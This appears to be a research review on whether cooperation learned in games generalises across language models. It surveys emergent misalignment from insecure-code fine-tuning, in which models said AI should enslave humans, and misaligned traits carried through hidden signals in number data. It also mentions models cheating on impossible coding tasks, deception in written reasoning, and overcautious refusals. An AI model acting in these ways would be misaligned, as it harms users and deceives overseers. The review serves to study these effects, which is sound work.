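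A questionnaire asks a model to describe itself, and that description can change without the model's behavior changing. Psychologists trust a narcissism questionnaire because people's answers correlate with other evidence, such as how their friends describe them. Nobody can assume the same for a language model, which may answer in whatever character the prompt suggests. A model's answers to related questions can also differ widely. In the self-driving car questions, the base GPT-4o rated saving the most lives about 96 out of 100 for appropriateness when a family member was in the car, but rated its willingness to buy such a car at only 66. It is hard to guess from either number what it would tell a parent who asked which car to buy.

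Social value orientation is closer to behavior because its questions ask for choices, but six choices about points are a narrow basis for a prediction. Models can also miss relevant differences between games. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, models also played a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and keep 75% of a sum or pass. If nobody ends it, the players get nothing in one version and half each in the other. Most models played the same way in both versions, although the ending ought to affect whether passing is worthwhile.

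The benchmarks have the advantage of measuring what the model does, but they are a poor measure of cooperation. They test whether an assistant refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones, avoids stereotypes and knows facts. A model could get a perfect score on all four and still help a user cheat a business partner, provided the request was polite and legal. Most benchmark questions also end after one answer, whereas people often reveal what they want, and whom it would hurt, only after several messages.

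Human judgments of a model's behavior over a longer exchange would be better evidence. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models on hidden-role games, in which players talk and vote while some hide which side they are on. People rated the trained models' behavior more favorably for strategic competence, persuasiveness and social usefulness. But the training aimed at reading and influencing other players, so these ratings don't necessarily show that the models became more considerate.

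Neither Jiao and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues scored free conversation, advice or agent work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. *Pedagogical Games* comes closer to agent work, but its count of harmful actions doesn't show how a model treats other people affected by its user's request. With the user who wants to leave a business partner with a shared debt, a cooperative assistant might help the user leave the partnership while pointing out what the partner is owed, or suggest a settlement that both could accept. A model that refused to help or lectured every user would score well on concern for the partner, so researchers would have to score both the harm to the partner and the help that the user received. XSTest provides a similar check on models that seem safe only because they refuse too much.

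## Narrow training outside games that changes behavior broadly

Researchers have trained models on narrow tasks outside games and scored the models' free conversation and advice. In several cases, training on one kind of task changed how a model answered questions on unrelated subjects. This evidence is only indirectly relevant to games, because the training tasks were mostly code, advice and conversation.

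### Insecure code

In the best-known case of emergent misalignment, published in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that did not mention security. Every answer contained only code with a security hole and did not warn the user. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks.

The researchers then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o rated how harmful each answer was from 0 to 100, and a similar check removed incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or recommended crimes. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

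Three control experiments did not produce this behavior. A model trained on secure code stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but it did not become malicious on ordinary questions. The insecure-code model, by contrast, usually still refused openly harmful requests. The third control is the most informative because the model learned to write the same insecure code without becoming misaligned. In its training examples, the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples matters, not just what it writes.

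Their second dataset shows that the effect also depends on format. They told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue number sequences, and removed the instruction from the resulting data. The 14,927 sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Models trained on them gave misaligned answers mainly when the questions had a format similar to the training prompts. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer as a Python string, including models that had seemed unaffected when asked the original questions. The harmful behavior spread to new subjects, but its frequency still depended on the prompt's format, as it did for the game-trained models of Tennant and colleagues.

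### Rewarding good behavior in conversation

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked whether good behavior can spread in the same way. They chose fifteen traits to train, including truthfulness, openness to correction, and treating people in a way that would still look fair if they swapped places. A language model wrote conversations that each combined a trait with one of twelve domains, such as medicine, law or education. The conversations involved competing interests or uncertain facts, so that neither a refusal nor generic helpfulness would be enough. Each conversation came with criteria for scoring the answer.

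These conversations made up 5% of an otherwise standard mixture of reinforcement learning data. The baseline model was trained on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of compute. Most of the game studies had no such control.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested both models on 53 independently built evaluations of deception, cheating, safety and health advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them (83%), and its average score was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

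In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Four of the results are below, on a scale where 1 is best.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Trained on health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
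| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference is small enough to be chance. The improvement on coding is harder to dismiss because advice to patients has little in common with software tests that a program can pass only by cheating. In the opposite experiment, the researchers left health and science out of the training, and the model still improved on health evaluations.

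Another control used the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. It produced no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, while rewarding beneficial answers improved results on seven. Realistic conversations were therefore not enough without a reward that favored beneficial answers over merely helpful ones.

Trait training also raised the refusal rate from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday chats. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals explain only part of the improvement.

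A larger problem is that the evaluations may not differ much from the training. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a test for deception and a reward for truthfulness may measure the same tendency. Rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty in health conversations also trains honesty directly. The study is strong evidence that honesty learned in one subject carries over to others, but weaker evidence that training one virtue produces a different one. For games, the corresponding question is whether training a model to cooperate with a partner also makes it more honest or more concerned for outsiders.

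One of the twelve domains was "games and multi-agent interactions", which covers negotiation, hidden information and repeated play. Jagadeesh and colleagues report no run on that domain alone and no test on matrix games, so the domain's contribution is unknown.

### Learning an ethical outlook from refusals

The written reasons in training answers can carry over too. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model they had trained to be helpful but not safe. More than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half ordinary helpful answers and half responses to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. A larger model had rewritten these responses to follow one of four sets of principles: consequentialist, deontological,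 virtue-based, or subordinate to human authority.

Every version became safer on other kinds of requests, and even the least safe gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model. This generalization is fairly narrow, because all the tests still involved refusing harmful requests.

The researchers also asked each model whether it would say each of 360 statements about ethics, and these results were more surprising. Models trained on consequentialist responses leaned toward utilitarian statements, and those trained on deontological responses leaned toward statements about rules and duties. The version trained to be subordinate followed its principles less clearly. So training a model on how to decline requests for help with harassment can give it a general moral outlook, or at least teach it to describe itself as having one.

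The utilitarian and deontological models of Tennant and colleagues had no written reasons from which to learn an outlook.

### Why a general change may fit narrow data

A common explanation is that narrow training can change which character a model imitates. A model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in order to predict text by many kinds of people, and later training brings out one of them, the helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah call this the persona selection model, according to Jagadeesh and colleagues. On this account, a model can learn to write insecure code either by learning a rule that applies only to code or by becoming more like a character who would write such code. The second may require a smaller change to the weights because the model can already imitate that character. But the character also has views on other subjects, so the model's answers on those subjects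 change too.

An example with invented numbers shows why the user's request matters. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the model acts as a helpful assistant rather than a malicious one. Suppose also that the helpful assistant would silently insert a security hole 1% of the time and the malicious one 80%. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 80. After one example, the helpful assistant is still favored by 12.5 to 1, but after two, the malicious one is favored by 6.4 to 1. If the user had asked for the insecure code, both characters would have supplied it, and the odds would not have changed. This matches what Betley and colleagues found in their control, though fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation.

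Measurements inside models support the explanation. Betley and colleagues describe work that found a "toxic persona" feature in a model's internal activity. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on prompts unrelated to code. The same work found that at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure to produce broad misalignment. This also fits the explanation, since a malicious character would be unlikely to write good code half the time.

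Some traits, however, can spread through training data that gives no meaningful clue about its author's character. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* used a GPT-4.1 model, made misaligned by training on insecure code, to write number sequences. The researchers then removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, although a reader would see nothing malicious in them. This matters for studies in which another model writes the training answers, as Claude did for An and Du.

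Training can also teach a model to treat some users differently from others, when the rewards favor doing so, instead of changing its character in general. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 chat models with simulated user satisfaction as the reward. Half of the users wanted approval for a bad idea, such as taking up smoking to stay thin, and the other half were open to better advice. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model's answers were to the first group. This gap shrank with model size in simulated therapy (correlation −0.84) but grew with model size in general advice (+0.81). The study tested only the kinds of conversation used in training, so it does not measure broad transfer.

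### Models that describe their own habits

A model may be able to report a change that training makes to its character. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Betley and others fine-tuned models to make risky economic choices. When asked how they decided between two lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. This suggests that training on choices can produce a tendency the model can name. Choosing between lotteries is also closer to choosing a move in a matrix game than writing code is.

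A model can report a tendency that is not a character trait. In a later experiment in the same paper, Plunkett and others trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could report these weights fairly accurately, although one can't infer from random weights what kind of person would use them. Wang and others also produced the risk-seeking habit with only a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations, and the model could still describe the habit.

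Researchers could ask similar questions of a model trained on the prisoner's dilemma. An answer such as "I usually choose action1" would indicate a memorized policy, while "I try to get a good result for both players" would be better evidence of a disposition. Researchers would still need to check the second answer against the model's behavior, because a chat assistant is likely to describe itself as cooperative even without the training.

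### Training cooperation directly

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 24 traits, one at a time, including cooperation. They used 50 example answers per trait and had another language model score each fine-tuned model on all 24 traits. The figures below are averages over the three models, in standard deviations of the transformed scores.

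| Trait measured after cooperation training | Change |
|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Agreeableness | −0.52 |
| Care for the user | −0.52 |

All four changes are the opposite of what we would expect from a general prosocial character. The models may have learned to go along with whoever was asking, which would explain the harmful compliance but not the punitiveness or the loss of agreeableness. The result is tentative because Hunter and colleagues do not define cooperation in the paper and ran each training only once.

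Part of the change may also have little to do with cooperation. Training one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, on any of the traits tended to make it care less about the user (−0.99 on average) and comply more with harmful requests (+0.56). Hunter and colleagues call this drift and found that it moved the model back toward its state before instruction training. Training on neutral examples caused smaller changes in the same direction (−0.34 and +0.15). Fine-tuning an assistant on a game could likewise make it less considerate without teaching it anything about cooperation.

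Side effects also depend on the training method. When two models both had supervised training, the side effects in one predicted those in the other fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation between the side effects of supervised training and those of reinforcement learning was only 0.42. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is on the right track but leaves much unexplained, including this difference between methods. Betley and colleagues used supervised training, so their results are an uncertain guide to what reinforcement learning on a game would do.

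### What this predicts for game training

None of these studies trained models on a game while separately varying the setting, answer length and meaning of the moves. The predictions that follow are inferred by comparing studies that also differ in many other ways.

Realistic dialogue probably helps transfer, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient. Training on number sequences spread misalignment without any dialogue, and rewarding helpfulness in realistic conversations produced no significant gains. Realism may matter mainly because realistic situations give a model more ways to show its character.

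Longer answers have the same advantage. A choice between "action1" and "action2" contains at most one bit of information, while a one-paragraph answer to a patient can show honesty, caution and concern, and the reward can favor all three.

The meaning of the trained act is probably the most important of the three, given the control in which the user asked for insecure code. Under the persona explanation, an action changes a model's character only if some characters are more likely to take it than others. Cooperating with tit-for-tat reveals little about character because it also benefits a selfish player, and it reveals even less if the move is called "action1". Apart from drift, this kind of training should therefore have little effect on ordinary conversation.

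By the same reasoning, training a model to be selfish, as Jiao and colleagues did, should carry over more broadly than training it to cooperate, because a helpful assistant would often cooperate without that training but would rarely exploit a loyal partner.

To teach a more general disposition, cooperating in a training game should lower the model's own payoff and help a partner who cannot return the favor. The game should require written reasons and include cases in which going along with the other player harms someone else, so that the model cannot succeed by complying with everyone. If such training changes a model's behavior, the effect will probably appear first in prompts that resemble the game, as misalignment did in prompts that resembled code.

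In *Pedagogical Games*, training on purely numerical public goods games reduced harmful actions elsewhere, which is harder to reconcile with these predictions. The persona explanation can account for this result if paying into a shared fund at one's own expense is more typical of a considerate character than choosing "action1" is. But that explanation was proposed after the fact, and testing it would require the same training with a neutral reward.

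## Whether cooperation is a single trait in language models

How far cooperation trained in one game spreads depends partly on whether the model already has one cooperative trait that influences its choices in many games or a separate habit for each kind of game. Training that strengthens a single trait in the prisoner's dilemma should change the model's play in other games too, whereas changing one of several separate habits could leave the others unchanged. Researchers can look for a single trait without training a model on any game, either by comparing how existing models play across games or by looking for a pattern of internal activity that influences play in several games.

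If cooperation is a single trait, models with more of it should cooperate more than other models in most games, and changes to a game that affect nobody's interests should have little effect on how often they cooperate. A model could still cooperate more often in some games than in others. Even the human "cooperative phenotype" amounts to modest correlations between games.

### Twenty-five models in 38 games

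The broadest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The average cooperation rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Success in coordination games varied much less, from 62% to 85%. The letters for the moves changed at random between trials, so a preference for one label can't explain the spread in cooperation rates.

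The cooperation rate is an average over ten games (four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three others), so it can't show whether a model that cooperates in one game also cooperates in the rest. It also combines behavior toward kind and hostile partners, and in early and late rounds. Separating these gives a clearer picture (all figures are percentages).

| Model | Average cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) |
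|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 in round 9, but never in round 10, the last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Its earlier cooperation therefore looks like a way to earn more in later rounds. Claude's cooperation in the last round could come from concern for its partner, or Claude may not have considered that its partner couldn't retaliate afterward. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

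The nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the 16 smaller ones also played against each other. This difference in partners affects the exact size of the gap but can't explain most of it, since GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated even after its partner did.

The study concludes that cooperation and aggressive bargaining are separate traits. Its evidence is the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if their demands total more than 100. Models demanded 32% to 51% on average, regardless of how much they cooperated elsewhere. But these figures come from matches between models, which only the 16 smaller models played, and none of those cooperated more than 57% of the time. The study also reports no correlation between the two measures, but Anthropic's models, which had the highest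 average cooperation rate of any developer's, demanded 32% to 41%, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. If anything, this difference suggests that the two traits are linked.

The trust games provide better evidence against a single trait. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 19.9% of the time but scored 0.59 on the study's 0-to-1 index of trust, slightly above the average of 0.57 for Anthropic's models. GPT-5 Nano was lowest on both measures. So low cooperation goes with low trust in some models but not in others.

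A principal component analysis of all the games also showed no dominant trait. This method finds the combinations of measurements that best capture how the models differ. The best one accounted for 24.8% of the variation and the next for 10.1%. This is only a rough test of whether cooperation is one trait, because the measurements included how random and how consistent a model's choices were.

Cooperation also changed sharply between generations of models. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Developers can evidently change how much a model cooperates by a large amount, whether or not they intend to, but we can't tell from this comparison which part of the training caused the changes.

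### The same game with different numbers or a different story

Multiplying every payoff by the same number should not change how a model plays. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this with five commercial models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Each model played the ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The payoffs were penalties to minimize. Each player received 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. They ran every version in five languages and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish, for a total of 10,000 games.

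The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten factors, in percent. The last two columns show how many percentage points more each model cooperated when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, factors 0.01 and 0.1 | Persona effect, larger factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1 | 45.2 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
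| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 68.0 | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2 | 87.2 | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9 | 49.4 | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 91.0 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Grok had both the lowest and the highest rate in the table, so a ranking of models by cooperativeness would depend on the units. The rates for Claude Haiku and Qwen changed by less than 10 points, which is compatible with a fairly stable tendency. The changes also went in different directions, and six of the ten pairs of models had negatively correlated responses to the factor. People's cooperation can also depend on the stakes, though usually only modestly, so some sensitivity doesn't rule out a trait.

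When the penalties were tiny, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative, and Qwen and Grok did so at every penalty size. Han and colleagues don't identify a cause. The prompt sets the game in a criminal interrogation, so a model might have taken "cooperative" to mean helpful to the police, though the moves were labeled only "Option A" and "Option B". The word "cooperative" in a prompt did not reliably produce cooperation.

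The choice of payoffs could also decide whether a test of cooperation training on Grok had any room to show an improvement.

Changing the story around a game has a more uniform effect. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) had nine models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, described either neutrally or in one of three moral settings: business partners who had promised to report their earnings honestly, rival AI companies tempted to misuse private data, or manufacturers choosing between a cheap process and a clean one. The opponent always cooperated or always defected. In half the conditions, the game ended early if the model earned too little.

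All nine models cooperated more in the moral settings. GPT-4o went from 20.1% to 68.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 34.0% to 55.8%, and Qwen3 235B from 0% to 7.9%. The models ranked in a similar order with and without a moral setting, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is some of the best evidence that models differ in a stable cooperative tendency. However, both rankings average over the same two games, so it shows that the tendency is stable across stories but not that it is stable across games.

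Every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. One reason is that the public goods game allows partial contributions. When Backmann and colleagues counted only full contributions, GPT-4o's score dropped a lot, while the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. The researchers also suggest that the prisoner's dilemma prompt, which has to spell out the result of every combination of moves, may make defection look acceptable.

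Most models behaved best toward the business partner, whom cheating would harm directly, and worse when the victims were outsiders, such as users whose data a company misused. General concern for others doesn't explain the difference, since both kinds of victim have interests at stake. The partner's role might explain it, because the players were competitors in the settings where outsiders suffered.

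### Cooperation through the stages of ordinary training

Finished models from different companies differ in size, data and training methods, so the effects of these are hard to separate in a comparison. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by comparing successive versions of the same model. It used seven families of open models, each with a version trained only to predict text, one that then received supervised fine-tuning, and one trained further on preferences or rewards. This is ordinary training meant to make a model useful, not prosocial game training.

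Copies of each version played together for 200 rounds, and each player could see up to the last 40. The table gives cooperation rates in percent for five games, averaged over the payoffs tested.

| Game | Text prediction only | After supervised training | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contribute to a shared pool | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Common pool: take less from a shared resource | 65 | 31 | 23 |
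| Donation: pay so that two others benefit | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| Volunteer: pay so that everyone benefits | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Assurance: join a project that needs enough members | 87 | 76 | 78 |

Cooperation fell in all five games after supervised training, as it would if training had weakened a single trait. But it fell by 40 points in the donation game, where giving always lowers the giver's score, and by only about 10 in the assurance game, where joining is the best choice if enough others join. This pattern fits models that have become better at pursuing their own score, which would reduce cooperation more in the donation game than in the assurance game.

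The version trained only on text prediction donated between 53% and 54% of the time in the donation game, whether the two others together gained 1.1 or 2.4 times what the giver gave up, so its choices may have depended little on the payoffs. Some of the apparent loss of cooperation could then be a change from nearly arbitrary choices to choices that respond to the game.

The results from the traveler's dilemma are harder to reconcile with a single trait. Two players each claim an amount, and both receive roughly the lower of the two claims, with a bonus for the lower claimant and a penalty for the higher. Both do well if both claim a lot, but each can gain by slightly undercutting the other. After supervised training, the average claim rose from about 40 to 67 on a scale where 0 is the lowest permitted claim and 100 is the highest. High claims are the cooperative choice, so the training made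 models more cooperative in this game but less cooperative in the others. However, claims could also have risen because the models came to prefer large numbers.

Models also tended to cooperate less when they saw more past rounds, a decline known from earlier work as the "memory curse". Averaged over six games, showing players 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 point for the text-prediction versions, 8 points after supervised training and 11 points after the final stage. Supervised training made the decline larger in six of the seven families.

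One-shot results also predicted repeated play poorly. In a single decision in the volunteer game, the final version cooperated 2.7 points more than the supervised version, but in repeated play it cooperated 7.3 points less. The difference shifted in this direction in all seven families. Researchers who tested only single decisions could therefore conclude that a training stage had increased cooperation when it had reduced cooperation between copies of the model in repeated play.

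### How to find and apply a steering vector

Researchers can test for a shared trait more directly by taking measurements inside a model. As the model processes text, each layer represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. If the activations for generous and selfish answers differ in a consistent way, researchers can add that difference while the model is running and see whether its choices change.

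Sun and Zhang (2026), in *PERSONA VECTORS IN GAMES*, did this with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, as follows.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 everyday moral dilemmas, for example about giving to charity or helping a coworker.
2. Qwen answered each dilemma under five instructions to be altruistic and five instructions not to be.
3. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how altruistic each answer was from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other one less.
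4. They averaged Qwen's activations over the words of each answer, subtracted the non-altruistic average from the altruistic one, and averaged the differences over all pairs. The result is the steering vector.
5. While Qwen played a game, they added a multiple of the vector to its activations at layer 20 of 28.

As a simplified example with three numbers instead of thousands, suppose the activations average (3, 1, 0) for altruistic answers and (1, 1, 2) for the others. The steering vector is the difference, (2, 0, −2). If a new prompt produces (4, 5, 6), adding the vector once gives (6, 5, 4), and subtracting it gives (2, 5, 8). The rest of the model then uses the altered numbers. The prompt and the weights stay the same.

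Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, built their vector from the dictator game instead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish". The model gave away an average of 49.1% of the money with "generous", 22.1% with "selfish" and 46.4% with neither word.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features, each of which often corresponds to a recognizable idea. Each feature has a direction, a list of numbers as long as the activations, and a strength for each prompt. The researchers kept features that distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one and did so in the same way in eight reworded versions. They selected 2,048 features, 0.024% of the total, and later narrowed these to 655 that were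 active mainly on one of two kinds of task, quick judgments or step-by-step reasoning. At each layer, the steering vector is

f = Σ (strength under "generous" − strength under "selfish") × direction

The sum runs over the selected features at that layer. To steer the model, the researchers replaced its activations h with h + αf. A positive α pushes the model toward the generous pattern and a negative α toward the selfish one.

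They also checked that the features affected the choices and didn't just accompany them. While the model read the generous prompt, they set selected features to the strengths they had under the selfish prompt. Doing this with 328 features that were active mainly on reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for an equal-sized random sample of the unclassified features.

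### What the vectors changed

Zhang and colleagues applied the dictator-game vector unchanged to ultimatum, public goods and trust games. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. Contributions to the public good and offers in the ultimatum game also rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering. The vector barely changed the model's answers to three short reasoning problems with numerical answers, so it did not simply make every number larger.

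The result is evidence that something the model uses in the dictator game also affects its behavior in other games, but it is less clear that this is altruism. In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised the lowest offer the model would accept as the responder. A more altruistic responder should accept lower offers, because rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. A preference for equal splits would explain the higher minimum, and so would a tendency to name larger sums whenever the question is about dividing money. The three reasoning problems are a weak check on the second explanation because each has a single correct answer and none involves dividing anything.

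An advantage of Sun and Zhang's vector is that it came from dilemmas about everyday life rather than from a game. In the dictator game, the model gave $15 out of $100 without steering and up to $55 with the vector added three times over. It also cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma with the vector added. The effect carried over from ordinary situations to games, which is the opposite direction from the transfer that game training aims for.

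Steering away from altruism worked much less well. Subtracting the vector made the model slightly more selfish at first, but subtracting more than twice its size increased offers in the dictator and ultimatum games. The model was already giving little, so it had less room than Llama to become more selfish. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale inside the model, which is another reason to expect selfish and cooperative training to teach different things.

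Steering also affected the model's words differently from its choices. In a game in which the model could compensate someone it had harmed, strong steering tripled the altruism ratings but raised the payment by only 50%. A forgiveness vector, built by the same method, made the model's answers sound more forgiving in a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it. Yet the model sent that partner less money, explaining that smaller amounts were a careful way to rebuild trust. A study that rated only the explanations would have counted this as a success, even though the model's choices had become less forgiving.

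Another vector shifted the model's predictions of other players' generosity more than the altruism vector did. So the model seems to represent its own generosity and other people's generosity partly separately. Cooperation in games such as the stag hunt often depends on both.

### How one direction can produce uneven play

The comparisons between models make cooperation look like several separate traits, while the steering experiments suggest a component shared across games. Both can be true, because each game can have its own starting level of cooperation, set by its payoffs, wording and familiarity, and the shared component can raise or lower cooperation from that level.

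Suppose the probability of cooperating is 1 / (1 + e^−(b + a)), where b depends on the game and a is a generosity component that is the same in every game. For invented values of b, raising a from 0 to 1 has the following effect.

| Game | b | Cooperation with a = 0 | Cooperation with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2 | 12% | 27% |
| Public goods | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 88% | 95% |

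One component affects how the model plays all three games, yet the model plays them very differently from one another both before and after the change. The size of the effect also varies, from 7 to 23 points, even though the component acts equally strongly in each game. If different models have very different values of b, their cooperation rates in two games may hardly correlate even if every model has the component. Changing the units of the payoffs could also change b, as it seems to have done for Grok.

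Cooperation rates in two settings can rise together across models because some companies trained for good behavior in each setting separately. The stable ranking of the nine models across moral and neutral stories therefore does not prove that a single component inside each model produces cooperation in both.

The steering results have a similar limit. Subtracting one average from another always gives a single vector, however many separate things distinguish the two sets of answers. The 655 features behind the dictator-game vector include some that promote words such as "equal" and others that promote words such as "zero". Steering with their sum could work in several games because a different part of it matters in each.

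Neither kind of evidence shows what fine-tuning on a game would do. In a steering experiment, researchers add a chosen direction to the model's activations in every game they test. The model's response in the trust game shows that it can use the signal there, but not that it would produce the signal without steering. A fine-tuned model has to produce the signal itself, and training may have changed its responses only on prompts that resemble the training prompt.

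Training also need not use the generosity direction if a simpler behavior earns the same reward. Always printing "action1" was enough for Tennant and colleagues' joint-payoff reward, and learning to do so could leave a usable generosity direction unchanged. Longer or more varied training could still create such a direction in a model that lacked one.

COOPSHIFT follows real training, but no stage of that training targeted cooperation, and each stage changed many things at once. Liu and colleagues tested seven stages of one model family and found that a round of reinforcement learning on following instructions raised average cooperation in both one-shot and repeated play, but did not remove the larger decline that came with a longer history. Training can thus raise a model's cooperation in several games without fixing a weakness that appears only in longer games.
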